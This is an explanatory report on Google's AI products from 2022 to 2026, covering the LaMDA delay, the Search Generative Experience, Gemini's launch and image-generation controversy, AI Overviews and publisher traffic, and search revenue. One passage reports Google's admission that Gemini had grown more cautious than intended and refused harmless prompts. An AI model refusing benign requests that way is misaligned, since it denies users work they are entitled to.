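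Other insiders supported the claim about revenue. Current and former employees said executives feared that public demonstrations of AI could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Search advertising provided most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

The US Justice Department made a similar argument in its antitrust case against Google in autumn 2023. To win, it had to show harm to consumers, and it argued that Google had delayed AI search to protect its monopoly. It cited how fast Google moved once Microsoft had entered the race, according to Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*. Raghavan, the head of search, testified that it was "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of concerns about "factuality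 and toxicity". Pichai gave the same explanation on a podcast in 2026, saying that LaMDA had not been reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

Google's speed after ChatGPT shows that it already had the technology, which Raghavan did not dispute, but it doesn't show why the company had waited. Raghavan's explanation is harder to accept because Bard still invented facts when Google released it in March. If factuality had been the deciding reason for the delay, the delay should have lasted until the models improved. Google's executives may well have believed their safety concerns, but they stopped acting on them when a competitor threatened the business, and in that sense Suleyman was largely right. However, no document or named witness describes a decision to hold back a particular product to protect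 advertising.

### Search that writes its own answers

On 10 May 2023, six days after Tiku and De Vynck's article, Google announced at its annual developer conference that it would put AI-written answers into its search engine. Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, carried the Post's report on the event without a byline. beSpacific lists the article under its Post headline, "Google is changing the way we search with AI. It could upend the web", also without naming a reporter, so whether De Vynck worked on it is unconfirmed.

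Google named the feature the Search Generative Experience, or SGE, and offered it only to people who signed up. Nieman Lab quotes one of Google's examples, a question about whether Bryce Canyon or Arches is better for a family with a dog and children under three. Ordinary search engines handle such questions badly because few web pages answer every part, so the user has to search for dogs, small children and each park separately, then combine the results. SGE wrote a combined answer above the usual links and let the user ask follow-up questions.

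Bard answered mainly from patterns it had learned in training. Cathy Edwards, a vice president of engineering, told the Post that SGE was "more directly grounded in our search results". SGE wrote an answer, checked it against websites and placed links to them beside the text. The Post's columnist Geoffrey Fowler found that users could also expand an answer to see the sources for each sentence. Checking against websites would probably have helped with Bard's telescope error, since a page on the first picture of an exoplanet would have contradicted it. But it can't correct a mistake that the websites share, and a model can misread an accurate page.

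Google also restricted what SGE could say. On sensitive matters such as health, finances and contentious political issues, it returned links or a news article instead of a written answer. Google had tried to stop it from adopting a personality, as other chatbots had done when users provoked them. "It's not going to talk about its feelings," Edwards said. These limits made SGE duller than Bard, which Google was presenting as a creative collaborator, but they suited a search engine whose users expect facts.

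When the system classified a search as commercial, it automatically included advertisements in the answer. These could recover some of the income that Google might lose from paid links, though in May 2023 nobody could know how much. Google had therefore designed a way to protect its revenue before it offered AI answers to most of its users. That fits Suleyman's argument, but any company that depends on advertising would have done the same, whatever its reasons for waiting.

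Publishers had more to lose. For two decades they had let Google copy and index their pages because it sent them readers they could show advertisements or sell subscriptions to. An AI answer could use a page's information and leave the reader no reason to visit it. Google already displayed short extracts, or "featured snippets", above the links, and some publishers had called those theft. SGE went further because it rewrote the material, using a model that had probably learned from many of the same sites. Google declined to say exactly what data it had used to train the model.

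Will Nicholls, a wildlife photographer in Bristol who ran a website of tutorials, had seen the effect in a Google demonstration in February. An AI answer to a question about the best constellations for stargazing pushed his article on the subject down the page. "It feels a bit like plagiarism," he told the Post. Google replied that the traffic it sent to other websites was still growing despite its earlier changes, and Edwards said its research showed that users still wanted to hear from other people. The growth in traffic was weak reassurance because it came from years when Google displayed extracts, before SGE existed. Nicholls had a single example, but he was right to ask how many people would still click after reading a full answer.

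Google described all of this as "bold and responsible", a phrase Pichai had used with staff in December and that he and Hassabis had repeated when they announced the merger. At the conference, Manyika admitted there was a tension between the two words. He demonstrated a tool that translated a video into another language and altered the speaker's mouth to match. He said it could help people follow a lecture in a language they did not speak, but "bad actors" could use some of the same technology to make deepfakes, convincing fake videos of real people.

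Manyika's example concerned misuse by outsiders, which is easier for a company to admit than the tension employees had described to Tiku and De Vynck, between Google's own safety standards and its launch dates. Google resolved that second tension differently for each product. On the day of the conference, it dropped the waiting list for Bard, which had no advertising business comparable to Search's to damage. SGE remained an opt-in test, and by October Google offered it only in the United States, India and Japan, with a warning about its limits, according to Alba and Nylen. Google did not show AI Overviews, SGE's successor, to US users generally until May 2024.

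## Gemini, from the December 2023 launch to 2026

Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) described three sizes of the model. Ultra, the largest, was meant for the hardest tasks and received the most praise from Google, but the public could not yet use it. Pro was a general-purpose model, and Nano was small enough to run on a phone. Pichai presented them as the first result of the merger that had created Google DeepMind that spring. Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the start, whereas developers had usually trained separate parts for different kinds of data and joined them afterwards. Hassabis expected joint training to help with problems that mix these kinds of data.

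### What Google launched in December

Hassabis wrote that Ultra beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 widely used tests. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* that OpenAI's GPT-4 had held the lead on most of them. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects, Ultra scored 90.0 percent, and Google called it the first model to outperform human experts. Google ran the test in a new way that let the model reason before answering, which Hassabis said did much better than "just using its first impression". Google also calculated some GPT-4 scores that OpenAI had not reported. Part of Ultra's lead could have come from how Google ran the tests, though Ultra may well have been the better model.

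Bard users got Pro instead that day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* described Pro as Google's answer to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and noted that by Google's own account Pro beat it on many tests but not all. A year after ChatGPT came out, Google's free chatbot had roughly caught up with the original version. Owners of the Pixel 8 Pro phone got Nano, which summarised recordings and suggested replies in WhatsApp.

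Google held Ultra back for what it called "extensive trust and safety checks", including tests by outsiders who tried to make it misbehave. The delay put Google at a disadvantage because GPT-4 was already on sale, so it is better evidence of caution than the company's slogans. But Google publicized Ultra in December and finished the checks afterwards, much as it had advertised Bard before outsiders tested it.

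After a two-month wait, Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) recounts. It also put Ultra into a paid version called Gemini Advanced. The day before, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said, "We have the best model, today even". Fortune (2024) pointed out that he meant GPT-4, which was by then nearly a year old.

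### Pictures of people

In early February Google also let the chatbot make images of people. It turned the feature off on the morning of 22 February, and The Washington Post (2024) published an account the same day. The copy in the Anchorage Daily News has no byline, so De Vynck's involvement is unconfirmed.

A viral post on X appeared to show that Gemini, when asked for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers, had produced a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread such posts and accused Google of building a pro-diversity bias into its product. Google replied that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a company with users around the world, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here".

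Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding hidden words to users' prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". The system could choose these words at random and add several at once. Or Gemini might have been making more pictures than it showed and ranking them by skin tone. If it made ten, moved those with darker-skinned people to the front and showed the first four, users would mostly see darker-skinned people.

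Hidden words added to the prompt explain the Founding Father pictures better than reranking by skin tone does. Reranking can only promote pictures the model has already made, and a model trained on images from the web would seldom put a Founding Father in a Native American headdress unless the prompt asked for one. Reranking also doesn't obviously explain why the four men had such different backgrounds. Google could still have used both methods.

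Either method is a cheap fix for a real problem. Image generators learn from pictures and captions collected online, mostly from the United States and Europe, and reproduce the stereotypes in them. OpenAI had made a similar adjustment to its own image tool in 2022. Filtering billions of training images costs far more, but Mitchell argued that companies should work on the data rather than correct the results afterwards.

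A day later, Google explained the problem. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests "that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended and had refused harmless prompts. Raghavan's first point is compatible with both of Mitchell's mechanisms, because "tuning" could mean changed prompts, reranking or further training of the model. The refusals were a separate fault, because neither hidden words nor reranking would make a chatbot refuse a request.

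Before Google switched the feature off, a Post reporter asked Gemini for pictures of an attractive man, an attractive woman, a gay couple and people in three occupations, such as teaching. Gemini produced white people for these six prompts. That contradicts the broadest version of the complaint, that Gemini would not depict white people at all, and suggests that any hidden additions did not affect every request in the same way. The results reveal little about the historical pictures, because none of the prompts mentioned a period or an office such as pope. Six prompts from one reporter are also too few to show how common the fault was, which the Post called unclear.

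Some of the ridiculed pictures were less absurd than critics thought. Several Black African cardinals were contenders to succeed Pope Francis, and archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. But Gemini had also drawn a woman as pope, and the Catholic Church does not allow women to be pope.

Unlike the Bard advertisement, this failure came from a safeguard against one kind of bias, which Google had not tested on requests where it would obviously go wrong. In December, Google had promised Gemini the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any of its AI models, including for bias. But a separate model, Imagen 2, made the pictures, so checks on Gemini alone would not have found the fault. Pichai told employees that "we know the bar is high for us", Allyn (2024) reported for NPR. Google still misjudged a later image feature, a tool for altering satellite pictures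 in Google Earth, and withdrew it in August 2026, a day after releasing it (Hong, 2026, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*).

### AI Overviews and the websites below them

Raghavan had advised people to rely on Google Search, rather than the chatbot, for current events and contested subjects. Three months later, Google began showing AI Overviews, written by Gemini, at the top of search results across the United States. One soon told users to eat rocks. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* describes other early overviews that suggested putting glue on pizza and petrol in spaghetti, and stated that only 17 American presidents had been white.

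The model had taken jokes on web pages literally. Liz Reid, the head of search, responded with a post titled "About last week". Molla reported in *Google stops showing as many AI responses after backlash* that Google would use less material from social media, limit satire and show fewer AI answers on health. Tom's Guide reported in *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews* that the share of searches with an AI answer had dropped from 27 to 11 percent within a week of the launch.

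Google had had a year of public testing to find these problems. In April 2024, a month before the wider release, a Post review found that the answers were long-winded, sometimes misunderstood the question and sometimes included made-up information. The answers have since improved. A New York Times analysis in 2026 put their accuracy at 90 percent, which Google disputes as too low, according to the Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carries as *How Google is starting to win the AI race*.

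Website owners worried more about good AI answers than bad ones. De Vynck and Cat Zakrzewski interviewed some of them the week of the launch for *Web publishers brace for carnage as Google adds AI answers* in The Washington Post. One of them, Kimber Matherne, ran a recipe blog in Florida and got about 40 percent of her visits from Google. The reporters also found an AI answer about a leaking toilet that repeated a phrase word for word from The Spruce, a home improvement site.

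The Post's article gives three forecasts. Gartner, a research firm, predicted that traffic from search engines would fall 25 percent by 2026. Ross Hudgens, who runs the search consultancy Siege Media, expected a loss of at least 10 to 20 percent. Raptive, which sells advertising for about 5,000 websites, including Matherne's, estimated that their creators could lose about $2 billion and that some sites could lose two-thirds of their traffic.

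Raptive had the most direct interest in the outcome, because it depends on its clients' traffic, but it was the only one of the three whose method the reporters described. It had analysed thousands of search terms and compared ordinary results with those in the SGE test. This comparison can show how far a link moves down the page, but predicting how many clicks it will lose requires further assumptions. Hudgens's firm advises websites on how to appear in search results, so anxious publishers are potential customers.

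Traffic from Google to Jake Boly's reviews of workout shoes had fallen 96 percent in the previous year. He blamed AI summaries that cited his page, but Google had shown AI answers to only a small percentage of its users during that year, so they cannot explain most of a fall that large. Other changes in how Google ranked his site probably accounted for more of it.

Google answered publishers by saying it was proceeding in a "measured" way and, in Pichai's words, "prioritizing traffic to websites and merchants". When it launched AI Overviews, it also said that pages linked inside one got more clicks than they would have as ordinary listings, according to MediaPost's *Critics Decry Google's Gemini AI Move*. Even if true, this applied only to the few pages Google chose to link, and total clicks could still fall. De Vynck also discussed the change on the radio station KCRW, whose summary of *AI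 is coming to Google search* repeats the creators' warning about lost clicks.

Later data mostly support the publishers. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate from Similarweb, which measures web traffic, that worldwide search traffic fell 15 percent in a year. The share of Google news searches that ended without a click rose from 56 to nearly 69 percent in the year after the launch, so the share with at least one click fell by almost a third. Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on other links and clicked on a link in the summary itself only 1 percent of the time. This figure makes Google's claim about those links hard to believe, although Google was comparing the same page in two positions and Pew was not.

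These comparisons over time do not isolate the effect of AI Overviews, because people also moved to chatbots and social media. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, reports a more direct study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by about 40 percent, with "no measurable improvements in perceived search quality". Radsch, who directs a media centre at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, wants regulators to act on the result. University of Washington researchers found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia, which lost about 5 percent of its referrals from search, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes the researchers' measure.

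Publishers themselves report even larger declines. Ziff Davis, which owns technology and games sites, reported that its unpaid referrals from Google had fallen about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The 89 percent is a worst case, and DMG Media wanted the regulator to intervene. The range of these figures suggests that the harm depends heavily on the kind of site, so no single percentage describes the whole web. Gartner's 25 percent was a reasonable guess at the scale, and Raptive's two-thirds remains plausible for the worst-hit sites.

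Google now says it sends "billions of clicks to websites every week" through its AI features. PPC Land traces the claim through several executives' statements in July 2026. Without a figure from before AI Overviews, it doesn't show whether clicks have risen or fallen. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to let publishers keep their work out of Google's AI products, because he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Authorities in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India have since taken up the question.

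### Google in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, De Vynck drew on internal documents for The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*. In the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, an employee in Google's cloud division pressed colleagues to meet the Israeli Defense Ministry's urgent request for more access to Vertex, a service for applying AI to a customer's own data. The employee warned that the military would otherwise turn to Amazon, Google's partner and rival in an Israeli government cloud contract called Nimbus. Such warnings are common in sales, and this one may not have affected Google's decisions. In November 2024, an employee requested access to Gemini for the military, which wanted an assistant to process documents and audio. Google had said that Nimbus was not directed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services",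 and it had fired more than 50 employees who protested against the contract. The documents do not show how the military used the tools, and Google, Amazon and the Israeli military declined to comment. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.

By then Google was also turning Search into something more like a chatbot. In May 2025 it introduced AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. A year later it redesigned the search box to take longer questions and follow-ups, and added agents that watch for news such as a band's next concert. Axios' *Google reinvents search before AI rivals replace it* interpreted this as Google's attempt to change its main business before a competitor could. Google had been reluctant to risk that business in 2022.

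Google's newest models belong to the Gemini 4 series. The company made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and eight days later announced Neon, a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis. The programmer Willison (2026) lists two others, Hydrogen and Argon, and complains that the prices are confusing. The Gemini app had 900 million regular users in May 2026 and reached a billion by October. The Times attributed much of this recovery to Google's ability to put Gemini in products people already used, such as Gmail and Maps. Google has found it harder to keep researchers. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who had returned from Character.AI to help lead Gemini, left for OpenAI in 2026, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to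 Anthropic.

Chatbots have not ruined Google, as some feared they would. In the first quarter of 2024, search brought in about 57 percent of Google's $80 billion in revenue, or roughly $46 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it brought in $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is nearly 40 percent more than in the first quarter of 2024. Pichai also said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

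The narrower worry, that a written answer earns less than a page of links, has held up better. A marketing researcher told De Vynck and Zakrzewski that in 2024 Google mostly kept AI answers away from searches that carried valuable advertising, and placed them below the ads when it did show them. That is harder to do in an AI Mode conversation. In October 2026 Google's executives said that AI Mode still earned less than traditional search (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). Their statement is more credible because they had good reason to say the opposite.

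Growth in search revenue has also slowed during 2026, from 19 percent in the first quarter, as Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6 percent on 29 October, the day after the third-quarter results, and lost nearly $500 billion in value, several times the loss that followed Bard's telescope error. AI Mode was only part of the bad news, since Alphabet had also lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies and its total revenue fell slightly short of forecasts, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. But its cloud business, which sells computing power and AI to other companies, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion in the quarter. Search revenue is still growing, though it could shrink if AI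 Mode replaces ordinary searches faster than Google learns to sell advertising in it.
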